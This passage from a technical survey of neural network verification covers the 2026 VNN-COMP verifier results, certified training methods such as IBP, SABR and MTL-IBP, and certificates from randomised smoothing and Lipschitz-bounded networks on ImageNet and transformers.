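| Malware classifiers | 150 | 120 | 121 | 29 | 29 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 180 | 21 | 25 | 126 | 127 |
| Sentence classifiers | 1,080 | 161 | 418 | 662 | 662 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 54 | 139 | 38 | 47 |
| ReluSplitter | 120 | 28 | 96 | 24 | 24 |
| CIFAR-100 ResNets | 200 | 0 | 127 | 33 | 33 |
| Tiny ImageNet ResNet | 200 | 0 | 139 | 35 | 38 |
| Networks trained for certification | 60 | 0 | 27 | 11 | 11 |

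SuperSimple, a simple attack, found most of the counterexamples that the winner, α,β-CROWN, found. On the 16 of 24 benchmarks where SuperSimple solved at least one instance, it found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,087 for α,β-CROWN. More than half of the shortfall came from one benchmark whose counterexamples are hidden from gradient attacks.

The gap is much wider for proofs. On the same 16 benchmarks, SuperSimple proved 544 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 1,607. There is almost no difference on the malware classifiers, where one quick pass of linear bounds is enough. The difference is large on ReluSplitter, which uses networks from earlier competitions and rewrites some of them to make stable neurons unstable without changing the function the network computes. The rewriting makes the properties harder to prove, but α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both solved all 120 instances.

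The comparison overstates the value of search on the residual networks. SuperSimple ran on the machine without a GPU, where linear bounds take much longer to compute on networks of this size. The filter had also removed the images CROWN could prove. α,β-CROWN settled some of the remaining Tiny ImageNet instances in about a second, so those probably needed little or no search. A GPU might have let SuperSimple prove them too.

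Another entry, Agate, was an early prototype by David Shriver that combined interval bounds with input splitting. A bug made its counterexamples invalid and left it in last place, but it still proved 85 ACAS Xu properties, compared with 54 for SuperSimple. ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, so splitting them made up for bounds much looser than α-CROWN's. Agate proved no properties of the image classifiers it attempted, although software problems may account for some of those failures.

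### A verifier written with a coding agent

Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points, 65 behind α,β-CROWN. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using Opus 4.8. The name refers to "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program and an AI system writes the code.

The tool combines many known techniques, including linear bounds with adjustable slopes, a MILP solver and branch-and-bound on a GPU. It also uses zonotopes, which are regions made by applying a linear map to a box, and star sets, which add linear constraints to a similar description. Its developers think the GPU branch-and-bound may be partly new.

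Vibecheck solved 3,108 main-track instances, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and gave no wrong answers. It had or shared the top score on 15 of the 24 benchmarks. It was often slower, but this did not lower its score under the scoring rules. On a small version of the object detector YOLO, for example, α,β-CROWN took just over two seconds on most instances, while Vibecheck took 21 to 148 seconds.

The same university's older verifier, nnenum, solved 1,378 instances and came eleventh, though it ran without a GPU. Vibecheck's result suggests that a coding agent can greatly reduce the work of building a competitive verifier from published methods. It is weaker evidence of how well the agent would do without expert guidance. Bak has worked on neural network verification for years, helped to propose three of the 2026 benchmarks and is one of the competition's two general chairs, according to VNN-COMP.

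### What changed since 2025

α,β-CROWN came first of the seven tools in the 2025 ranking, followed by NeuralSAT, PyRAT and CORA, a zonotope-based tool from the Technical University of Munich. In 2026 Vibecheck entered in second place, PyRAT moved ahead of NeuralSAT, and CORA fell to sixth.

PyRAT switched from a machine without a GPU in 2025 to one with a GPU in 2026. The top eight tools in 2026 all used a GPU machine, though NNV, in fifth place, used the GPU only for a method with probabilistic guarantees. Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools again combined linear bound propagation on GPUs with branch-and-bound.

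The leading tools still search differently. According to Kaulen and colleagues, NeuralSAT uses conflict-driven clause learning, a technique from logic solvers. When the search closes a case, the technique records the combination of choices responsible so that the search can avoid repeating it. α,β-CROWN's main addition in 2025 was Clip-and-Verify, Zhou and colleagues' method for shrinking each case.

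No entry in either year relied mainly on a full MILP encoding or on multi-neuron constraints such as PRIMA's, so we can't tell from the competition how a dedicated tool of either kind would compare with the leaders. α,β-CROWN does use both MILP and cutting planes as components.

The scores can't measure progress from one year to the next either, because they are relative to that year's best tool and the benchmarks change. The organisers are considering a fixed set of benchmarks to measure progress.

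### Tuning and the choice of problems

Teams in VNN-COMP see each benchmark's networks in advance and must fix their tools' settings before the organisers publish the final test sets. Benchmark authors must generate instances from a random seed, so teams can tune their tools to a network and a type of property but not to the exact inputs in the final test.

Some teams change the method itself to suit the benchmark. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, first tests sample inputs for a counterexample, then moves from loose bounds to tighter ones and finally to exact analysis. Its developers choose where in this sequence to start for each benchmark. The winning results show what a tool can do when its developers have made such choices, but a user with a new network has to make them alone.

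Teams also help choose the benchmarks. Participants voted on which to include in the 2026 main track, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose at least seven of the 24 included. This doesn't seem to explain the team's win, because α,β-CROWN had or shared the top score on all 17 of the others and missed it only on three that its own team had proposed or helped to propose.

The time limits also favour methods that finish quickly. Six hours per benchmark is enough for hundreds of short runs but not for a proof that takes a day, and a team gains nothing from having many GPUs. A user who needs to verify one controller before deployment may be able to wait much longer.

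NeuralSAT's developers don't tune it, so its results give a rough idea of how a tool performs without this preparation. In 2026 it solved 2,637 main-track instances, 83% as many as α,β-CROWN. The two tools also use different algorithms, so tuning accounts for only part of the gap.

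## Does training a network for certification change the choice?

How a network is trained can matter more than its size. The standard test network in research on certified training is a seven-layer convolutional classifier, whose CIFAR-10 version has about 230,000 ReLU neurons and so falls in the large band. Verifiers can prove almost nothing about this network when it is trained on adversarial examples, but they can settle all but a few percent of the test images when it is trained for certification. Which verifier to use then depends on the training method and the perturbation radius.

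### Training on the worst case

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, usually the cross-entropy, which is large when a rival class scores close to or above the true class. If the true class scores s and the rivals score s₁, s₂ and so on, the loss is

ln(1 + e^(s₁ − s) + e^(s₂ − s) + …).

IBP training also computes this loss on worst-case scores, which are IBP's lower limit for the true class and its upper limit for each rival. Suppose the true class scores 4 on the unperturbed image and two rivals score 1 and 2.5, for a loss of 0.24. If the intervals are 3 to 5, 0 to 2 and 1 to 4, the worst-case scores are 3, 2 and 4. The second rival now has the highest score, and the loss is 1.41.

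Gowal and colleagues train on a mixture of the two losses:

L = κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) × (worst-case loss).

The weight κ starts at 1 and falls slowly to ½, where the mixed loss in the example is 0.82. The radius starts at 0, where the two losses are equal, and grows to its target. Gowal and colleagues found this gradual growth necessary. They also found that ending training at a larger radius than the one used for testing can produce networks that generalise better.

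Training with interval bounds works on large networks because the bounds are quick to compute. It raised the best certified accuracy from 22% to 32% on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, and from 81% to 92% on handwritten digits with perturbations of up to 0.3. Gowal and colleagues computed these results with a mixed-integer (MILP) solver instead of interval bounds, with a limit of ten minutes per image, to compare training methods fairly.

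### Why the intervals become tight

Two networks can compute the same function and have very different interval bounds. For x between −1 and 1, both of these equal x:

ReLU(x + 1) − 1 and ReLU(2x + 2) − ReLU(x + 2).

IBP bounds the first between −1 and 1, which is exact. It bounds the second between −3 and 3, because it treats the two terms as independent when they actually rise and fall together. The ordinary loss is the same for both networks, but the worst-case loss is lower for the first. IBP training therefore tends to produce networks that depend little on this kind of cancellation.

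Training for certification also makes neurons stable. A ReLU that stays off throughout the region has an output interval of zero width, so switching neurons off narrows the intervals in later layers. In *Certified Training* (2022), Müller, Eckert and colleagues used interval bounds to count unstable neurons in CIFAR-10 classifiers at 2/255. On average, 65.5% of neurons were unstable after adversarial training and only 1.18% after IBP training. If those shares were the same in every layer of the standard network, about 150,000 and 2,700 of its neurons would be unstable.

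Training a network for certification lowers its accuracy. In *CTBENCH* (2024), Mao, Balauca and Vechev compared the main training methods on the standard architecture. With ordinary training, the network classified 91% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly. With IBP training, it classified 67% of them correctly when trained for a radius of 2/255 and 49% when trained for 8/255. On Tiny ImageNet, accuracy fell from 48% to 27% at a radius of only 1/255. Handwritten digits are easy enough to classify that accuracy fell by less than one percentage point, even at a radius of 0.3.

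### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

IBP overestimates the worst-case loss, so one might expect a tighter bound to train a better network. CROWN-IBP training tries this by computing the worst-case loss from the linear bounds of the CROWN-IBP verifier. The original version blends these with plain interval bounds, using a weight β that falls from 1 to 0 as the radius grows. A later version bounds the loss directly instead of bounding each class's margin, which divides the work by the number of classes. Without this change, the method was impractical on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

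CROWN-IBP's tighter bounds helped in some settings and hurt in others. In CTBench, CROWN-IBP training gave a certified accuracy of 57.1% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with 56.0% for IBP. On Tiny ImageNet, it gave 22.1%, compared with 19.8% for IBP. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, however, it gave only 32.6%, compared with 35.3% for IBP, with almost the same ordinary accuracy. Other methods based on tighter relaxations have often done worse than IBP too.

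In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues traced the problem to two properties of the bounds, discontinuity and sensitivity. Training relies on gradients, which predict the effect of a small change in the weights. A discontinuous bound can jump after such a change, and a highly sensitive one can change so sharply that the gradient predicts the change poorly.

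CROWN's lower bound can jump even when the network's function barely changes. On the toy network, CROWN sets both lower slopes to 1 and gets a lower bound of −2. If both biases fall by 0.01, the neurons' inputs range from −2.01 to 1.99, so CROWN sets both slopes to 0 and the lower bound jumps to 0. A gradient computed before the jump would not reveal it.

Jovanović and colleagues looked for such jumps in a five-layer digit classifier with ordinary training. CROWN's bounds had more of them than the other relaxations because CROWN switches its lower line in this way. The researchers then measured both properties during certified training. DeepZ, a relaxation based on zonotopes, is continuous and fairly tight, but it was highly sensitive from very early in training. This would explain why training with it produces poor networks.

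Later tuning experiments suggest that the problem depends on the radius. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, used an automatic search to choose the final value of β. The best settings for high certified accuracy kept a substantial share of the linear bounds to the end at 2/255, but almost none at 8/255. Other researchers have tried to smooth the loss to make tight relaxations easier to train with, but Mao and colleagues still found intervals most effective.

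### Smaller boxes and blended losses

The most successful methods since 2022 keep the interval bounds but reduce their influence on training. SABR, the method that Müller and colleagues introduced, computes intervals over only a small part of the perturbation region. For each training image, it:

1. runs an attack to find an input with a high loss;
2. places a box around that input with radius λε, where λ is between 0 and 1, and moves the box if necessary so that it lies inside the region;
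3. computes the worst-case loss from interval bounds over this small box.

With λ = 1 this is IBP training, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes adversarial training. The loss may miss the true worst case because most of the region lies outside the box. The final certificates are still sound because a verifier checks the whole region after training.

Shrinking the box narrows the output interval more than proportionally. Most linear layers in the networks that Müller and colleagues studied multiplied the half-width by between 10 and 100. ReLU layers counteract some of this growth, and they counteract more of it for small boxes because more neurons stay off across the whole box. In the original experiments at 2/255, SABR reached 79% ordinary accuracy and 63% certified accuracy, compared with 67% and 53% for IBP. About 3.7% of the neurons in the SABR-trained networks were unstable, three times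 as many as with IBP but far fewer than after adversarial training.

MTL-IBP is simpler. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, take a weighted average of two losses, one computed on an adversarial example and the other on interval bounds:

L = (1 − α) × (attack loss) + α × (interval loss).

This α is unrelated to the slopes in α-CROWN. Its best value varies with the radius. On CIFAR-10, De Palma and colleagues used 0.5 at 8/255 but only 0.004 at 2/255. They also tried blending the output scores (CC-IBP) and the logarithms of the losses (Exp-IBP). All three methods gave similar results to one another and to SABR when carefully tuned, so the exact formula seems to matter less than being able to adjust the balance.

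The training loss that estimates the worst-case loss most accurately does not necessarily give the best trade-off. De Palma and colleagues compared each training loss with a branch-and-bound estimate of the worst-case loss on held-out images. The networks with the best trade-offs came from losses that were too high on average at 2/255 and too low at 8/255.

Another approach, TAPS, splits the network in two. It uses intervals for the first part and an attack for the second, so that the intervals' overestimate partly offsets the attack's underestimate. STAPS does the same on SABR's small boxes.

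Two methods add a teacher, a network of the same architecture that has already undergone adversarial training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduces CC-Dist, which trains the new network to reproduce the teacher's last hidden layer while also using the CC-IBP loss. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, which instead trains the new network to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the original. A separate interval loss keeps the new network easy to certify.

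### The methods under equal conditions

Papers on certified training often copy results for competing methods from earlier work, which may have used a weaker verifier or less tuning. CTBench reimplemented the methods in one library, corrected errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation, and tuned each method systematically. It verified the networks with MN-BaB, the branch-and-bound tool with multi-neuron constraints. Each cell below gives ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent.

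| Training | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 88.7 / about 0 | 78.7 / about 0 | 46.8 / about 0 |
| IBP | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 |
| CROWN-IBP | 67.6 / 57.1 | 48.3 / 32.6 | 28.4 / 22.1 |
| SABR | 77.9 / 63.6 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 30.6 / 21.0 |
| TAPS | 74.4 / 61.3 | 50.0 / 35.3 | 28.6 / 21.6 |
| STAPS | 77.1 / 64.2 | 51.5 / 35.1 | 30.6 / 22.3 |
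| MTL-IBP | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |

At a perturbation radius of 2/255, MTL-IBP beat IBP by eight points in certified accuracy and eleven in accuracy on unperturbed images. At 8/255, its lead in certified accuracy was only 0.1 points, so at that radius six years of new methods had mainly improved accuracy on unperturbed images.

The zeros in the first row are rough estimates, because MN-BaB certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. De Palma tested 500 images on his own adversarially trained teachers and certified 1.2% at 2/255, none at 8/255 and 17.4% on Tiny ImageNet. The last figure may be due to different training settings, but it shows that adversarial training doesn't always rule out certification at a very small radius.

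The methods also tended to fail on the same images. Mao and colleagues compared six certified digit classifiers at a radius of 0.3. Of the 10,000 test images, 9,180 were certified on all six networks and 452 on none. If the networks' failures had been independent, about 6,816 images would have been certified on all six, and almost every image would have been certified on at least one. Some images therefore seem hard regardless of the training method.

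Even CTBench compared only one setting of each method, although every method can trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues instead looked for each method's Pareto front, the settings at which neither accuracy can rise without the other falling. They tried 300 settings per method on each benchmark and verified the most promising with α,β-CROWN. They found that older methods had been poorly tuned. CROWN-IBP, for example, gained nearly six points of ordinary accuracy at 2/255 over the best earlier results.

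SABR and MTL-IBP still formed the combined front at 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet. SABR generally had better ordinary accuracy, and MTL-IBP had better certified accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods in the main comparison, including plain IBP, contributed to the front and differed modestly. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled.

### What branch-and-bound adds

An interval verifier is almost enough for a network trained with plain IBP. Müller and colleagues checked the same CIFAR-10 networks with intervals, DeepPoly and MN-BaB, and the results for IBP-trained networks hardly differed. In CTBench, MN-BaB left 0.1% of images undecided on the IBP-trained network at 2/255, and 0.2% at 8/255.

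As Müller and colleagues reduced λ, interval-certified accuracy fell quickly, even though the training still used intervals. DeepPoly lost precision more slowly. With MN-BaB, certified accuracy rose at first, because smaller boxes produced more accurate networks and branch-and-bound could still verify them. It fell only when the boxes became too small to keep the networks easy to certify.

At 8/255, branch-and-bound adds little because the best training settings still rely heavily on the interval loss. For MTL-IBP with α = 0.5, De Palma and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 34.61% with IBP alone and 35.44% with branch-and-bound, a difference of about 83 of the 10,000 test images.

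At 2/255, the best MTL-IBP networks used values of α between 0.001 and 0.01, although interval-certified accuracy generally rose with α. The settings that suit branch-and-bound are therefore poor for an interval verifier. In the CTBench results, moving from IBP training, where intervals are nearly sufficient, to MTL-IBP with branch-and-bound added 8.4 points of certified accuracy at 2/255 and 0.1 at 8/255. These gains reflect changes in both the training and the verifier, so they don't show how much branch-and-bound would add on one fixed network.

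Tiny ImageNet falls in between. De Palma and colleagues' networks reached a certified accuracy of about 26% with branch-and-bound. They also beat the best earlier result, 22.2%, with incomplete verifiers that need less computation, so branch-and-bound added at most about four points.

These results qualify the survey's advice to verify a certification-trained network with the method its training targeted. The advice works for IBP training, but networks trained with SABR or MTL-IBP, which also use interval bounds, need branch-and-bound for verification, at least at small radii. Mao and colleagues also compared the widths of interval bounds with those of optimal bounds and found that, at small radii, the networks with the highest certified accuracy had the loosest intervals.

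Long searches are rarely worthwhile. Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image without changing the Pareto fronts. At a perturbation radius of 2/255, this reduced the total verification time for the MTL-IBP networks from 1,311 to 208 hours. On Tiny ImageNet, a limit of 250 seconds was enough.

### The best results in 2025 and 2026

The table gives published results from leading methods, again as ordinary accuracy followed by certified accuracy. MTL-IBP is the CTBench version, which appeared at a conference in 2025. The table includes SortNet, from 2022, because it still leads at 8/255.

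| Method | Verifier | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | MN-BaB | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |
| CC-Dist | OVAL | 81.6 / 64.6 | 55.1 / 35.5 | 43.8 / 27.9 |
| AD-CERT | α,β-CROWN | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |
| SortNet | bound built into the architecture | 67.7 / 56.9 | 54.8 / 40.4 | 25.7 / 18.2 |

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy of the three ReLU methods on every benchmark, but it leads CC-Dist by at most half a point, and CC-Dist has higher ordinary accuracy on all of them. Melis and colleagues report a gain of up to 5.4 points over CC-Dist in a controlled comparison, but their own run of CC-Dist there certified only 59.8% at 2/255, almost five points below De Palma's published figure. They acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap.

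Differences of half a point are also close to the variation between training runs. De Palma trained each network six times, and CC-Dist's mean certified accuracy at 2/255 was 64.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.24 points. Under the same conditions, CC-Dist's teacher raised certified accuracy over CC-IBP's by 0.9 points at 2/255 and by 1.2 points on Tiny ImageNet. At 8/255, the teacher raised ordinary accuracy by one point but made no clear difference to certified accuracy.

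AD-CERT may not hold the record on Tiny ImageNet. Kaulen and colleagues report that their tuned MTL-IBP improved on earlier results by about two percentage points in both ordinary and certified accuracy. If that gain is measured from the CTBench network, its certified accuracy would be near 30%. Melis and colleagues' comparison doesn't include this result.

The published figures are probably somewhat too high for new images, because researchers in this field commonly tune training settings on the test images. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate validation images for CIFAR-10, every front was worse than its counterpart tuned on the test set.

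SortNet's lead at 8/255 is far too large for tuning to explain. It is a 1-Lipschitz network, so no output can change by more than the largest change to an input. A large enough gap between the top two scores therefore certifies robustness without a separate verifier. The design does much worse at the smaller radii. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at 8/255.

### What intervals can certify in principle

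Theory gives some support to both optimism and doubt about interval bounds. Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) that ReLU networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region with almost exact interval bounds. For any tolerance δ above zero, there is a network whose interval bounds over every box in the region are within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum.

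Two years later, the same three researchers proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (2021) that for any network that classifies three points, there is a valid specification about those points that interval analysis can't prove. They also proved a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. For any radius that leaves the regions around the points separate, there is a finite set of points that interval analysis can't prove any such network classifies robustly in full.

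The two theorems are compatible. Given a function and a tolerance, the first guarantees a suitable network, with as many layers and neurons as necessary. The second takes a network as given and guarantees that there is a specification its intervals can't prove. A smaller tolerance would require another network, which would fail on some still more demanding specification. The result about one hidden layer is also compatible with the first theorem, which allows deeper networks.

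SortNet computes a continuous function, so the approximation theorem implies that some ReLU network approximates it closely enough for intervals to certify the same test images at 8/255. That network might be far too large to build, and the theorem gives no way to find it by training. Any fundamental limitation of ReLU networks at this radius must therefore come from the size of practical networks or from how researchers train them.

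## What can be certified on ImageNet-sized networks and transformers?

The four families rarely prove anything about an ordinarily trained ImageNet classifier when every pixel of the photograph can change. Randomised smoothing works at this scale, and in 2025 it certified 64% of a sample of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 1. That radius limits the total change to the image rather than the change to each pixel. The guarantee applies only to a modified classifier and has a small chance of being wrong.

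### Where the usual verifiers stop

Li and colleagues list the largest dataset on which each kind of method has worked. This is CIFAR-10 for mixed-integer solvers, branch-and-bound and multi-neuron relaxations, and Tiny ImageNet for interval and linear bounds. Only randomised smoothing has worked on ImageNet.

Exact search has too many neurons to split. If just 1% of the three million neurons in VGG-16's first layer were unstable, there would be about 30,000 candidates for splitting. Interval bounds can be computed at this size, but on a network with dozens of layers they are usually far too wide to prove anything. IBP training keeps the intervals narrow but greatly reduces accuracy.

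The usual verifiers still help with large networks when only a few inputs vary, as α,β-CROWN showed on VGG-16 in the 2026 competition, or when all the inputs vary very little. They can also check a small component on top of a large model. Suppose a large network turns each photograph into 768 features, and a classifier with 200 ReLUs makes the decision from those features. An exact verifier may be able to prove that the decision stays the same for every feature vector in a given box. But this proof covers changes to the photograph only if someone also bounds how far those changes can move the features.

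### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns an existing classifier into a "smoothed" one. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in many copies of an image, runs the original classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer. A small change to the image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so the share of copies assigned to each class can change only gradually.

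Let p be the probability that the original classifier gives a noisy copy the winning class. If p is above ½, no perturbation smaller than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the winner. The size of the perturbation is its ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, because a normal variable has a 99% chance of falling less than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

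The formula comes from the worst possible base classifier. Moving the image shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount. Among all classifiers that assign the winning class to a share p of the original copies, that share falls fastest for the one with a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the movement. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original image, and the share falls to one half when the moved image reaches it.

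The original theorem, by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter in 2019, also uses the runner-up's probability p₂ and gives a radius of (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)). If the runner-up gets 0.5% of the votes in the example, the radius rises to 1.23. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) notes that the simpler formula never gives a larger radius, because p₂ is at most 1 − p. The simpler formula requires estimating only one probability.

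For a large network, p has to be estimated by sampling. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the winning class and another 10,000 to find a lower limit for p, with at most a 0.1% chance of error. Even if all 10,000 copies are assigned the guessed class, this limit is only 0.001 to the power 1/10,000, or about 0.9993, so the radius can't exceed 3.2σ. Using 100,000 copies would raise the maximum only to 3.8σ. Larger radii therefore require more noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

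Ordinary classifiers do badly on such noisy images, so recent systems first clean them with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. The theorem holds for any base classifier, so it covers the denoiser and classifier together without analyzing either. The cleaned image can still differ from the original in ways that make the classifier mislabel it, so Hedayatnia and colleagues fine-tuned their classifier on noise chosen to cause such mistakes. Their denoiser had 552 million parameters, and their classifier, a vision transformer called BEiT-v2, had 87 million.

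### Results on ImageNet

To compare these results with per-pixel certificates, we must convert the radii. If each of d pixel values changes by at most ε, the ℓ2 norm of the change is at most ε√d, so dividing an ℓ2 radius by √d gives a valid per-pixel radius. An ImageNet photograph has 150,528 values after the usual resizing, so √d is about 388. The radius of 1.16 therefore becomes 0.0030, or about 0.76/255, which is less than one brightness step. On a CIFAR-10 photograph, with 3,072 values, the same ℓ2 radius would become 5.4/255.

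The converted figure understates what the certificate covers, because the ℓ2 region also contains large changes to a few pixels. For example, a radius of 1.16 allows one pixel value to change from 0 to 1 if the others stay fixed.

The table shows the share of ImageNet photographs certified by Hedayatnia and colleagues' method and by an earlier diffusion method from Carlini and colleagues (2022).

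| ℓ2 radius | Per-pixel equivalent | Carlini and colleagues | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33/255 | 68% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 0.66/255 | 59% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.99/255 | 49% | 56% |
| 2.0 | 1.31/255 | 39% | 40% |
| 2.5 | 1.64/255 | 32% | 38% |
| 3.0 | 1.97/255 | 22% | 29% |

The newer system classified 79% of unperturbed images correctly at the noise level used for the first three rows and 68% at the higher level needed for the others. Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 photographs, so the true figure at a radius of 1 could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 73%. The gains over the earlier method are smaller than this uncertainty.

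The per-pixel radii common in other work still cannot be certified. A limit of 8/255 on every pixel of an ImageNet photograph corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 12.2. Certifying that radius with 10,000 noisy copies would require noise with a standard deviation σ of at least 3.8, nearly four times the full range from black to white.

### The price of a vote

A smoothing certificate can be wrong if the sampled votes are unrepresentative. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, argue that even an error rate below 0.1% makes the method unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that lowering it would take many more noisy copies. But when the votes are unanimous, doubling the number of copies squares the error probability at the same radius. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 copies would therefore reduce the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a million, though no number of copies can reduce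 it to zero.

The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so the original network has no guarantee if it is deployed without the vote. Prediction therefore also requires many runs of the network, and the procedure abstains when the vote is too close.

Certification takes even more computation. According to *RRISE* (2026), the original experiments used up to 100,000 copies of each ImageNet photograph. At that rate, certifying the 50,000 validation images would take over 1,500 GPU-hours, or nearly two minutes per image. Hu and colleagues note that most evaluations have therefore used at most 1,000 images.

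### Conformal guarantees

RRISE trains a second network to predict the vote shares, so a new image no longer needs thousands of noisy copies. These predictions can be wrong, so RRISE corrects them with conformal calibration, which uses errors on held-out examples to set a safety margin.

For instance, one could measure how much the second network overestimates p on 999 calibration images, sort these errors from smallest to largest, and subtract the 990th error from every later prediction. If a new image comes from the same distribution as the calibration images, the corrected prediction has at most a 1% chance of being too high.

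That 1% is an average over images, so the predictions could be consistently wrong for certain kinds of image, and an attacker who can choose the image could look for one of those. In ordinary smoothing, the error probability comes from the random noise, and its limit holds for every image, including one an attacker has picked.

Conformal methods can also bound a network's outputs. Kaulen and colleagues describe a conformal mode in the verifier NNV that scales better to large networks and inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees. If the calibration inputs are random points in the perturbation region, the guarantee covers another random point rather than the worst one, and adversarial examples may be too rare for random sampling to find.

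### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz-bounded network gives a certificate that holds with certainty and takes only one run of the network. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance r never moves its output by more than Lr. With distances measured in the ℓ2 norm, the gap between two class scores can then shrink by at most √2 × Lr. The certified radius is therefore

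R = (top score − runner-up's score) / (L√2),

as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain. With L = 1 and a gap of 0.5, the radius is 0.35. For networks like SortNet, which measure distance by the largest single change, the divisor is 2L.

Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives an upper limit on L, but this limit is usually far too high for an ordinary network. If twenty layers each have a constant of 2, the limit is about a million, so a gap of 0.5 would certify a radius of less than a millionth. Designers therefore build layers whose constant is 1, often using orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Training must also reward large gaps between scores, because a network with L = 1 can still give nearly tied scores and tiny radii.

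Keeping the matrices orthogonal has made large networks slow to train. Hu and colleagues sped up training with an update rule that moves the weights directly from one orthogonal matrix to another, using a short approximation for small steps. They also proved that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it shifts the image and possibly reverses its sign. Their network, LipNeXt, therefore replaces convolutions by shifting some channels by one pixel and mixing the channels with orthogonal matrices.

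The table gives their ImageNet results alongside two earlier Lipschitz-bounded networks.

| Network | Parameters | ℓ2 radius | Accuracy on unperturbed images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| BRONet, trained with extra generated images | 86 million | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |

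The two LipNeXt rows are separate networks, each trained for its own radius. At 36/255, LipNeXt's certified accuracy was only half a point higher than BRONet's, although it had more than 20 times as many parameters. Without the extra images, BRONet certified 37.6%. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters added 1.3 points at the larger radius and 0.9 at the smaller one.

An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 is also very small for a full-sized photograph. Spread evenly, it changes each pixel by only about 0.09/255. At a radius of 1, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified nearly three times the share of images that LipNeXt did, but they needed 10,100 noisy copies of each image.

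### Why attention is hard to bound

Standard attention, the operation that lets each token in a transformer use information from the others, has no Lipschitz constant. This is because it scores pairs of tokens by multiplying two quantities that both depend on the input, and a product changes faster when its factors are larger. For example, raising x from 1 to 1.1 increases x² by 0.21, but raising it from 100 to 100.1 increases x² by about 20.

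Some researchers replace the product with a squared distance, but the resulting bound gets worse as the input gets longer. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. *LipShiFT* (2025) instead builds a transformer-style vision network around shifts and gives certificates at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

Randomised smoothing avoids the problem because it never analyses the base classifier. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) applies smoothing to a larger version of BEiT, which classifies 88.6% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly.

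Linear bound propagation can handle standard attention over a limited input region, but it has to bound the products. If q and k both lie between −1 and 1, then

qk ≤ q − k + 1 and qk ≤ k − q + 1.

At q = 1 and k = −1, the true product is −1. The second bound matches it exactly, but the first gives 3. An earlier verifier always used the first. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) takes a weighted average of the two and adjusts the weight by gradient steps, much as α-CROWN adjusts its slopes.

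The tests used classifiers that judge whether a text is positive or negative. One word's embedding, the vector that represents the word, can move by up to ε in the ℓ1 norm, and the verifier searches for the largest ε it can certify. The table gives the average time per problem for film reviews on two GPUs.

| Model | Layers | Attention heads | Earlier bounds | Adjustable bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
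| Standard transformer | 1 | 8 | 0.06 s | 5.8 s |
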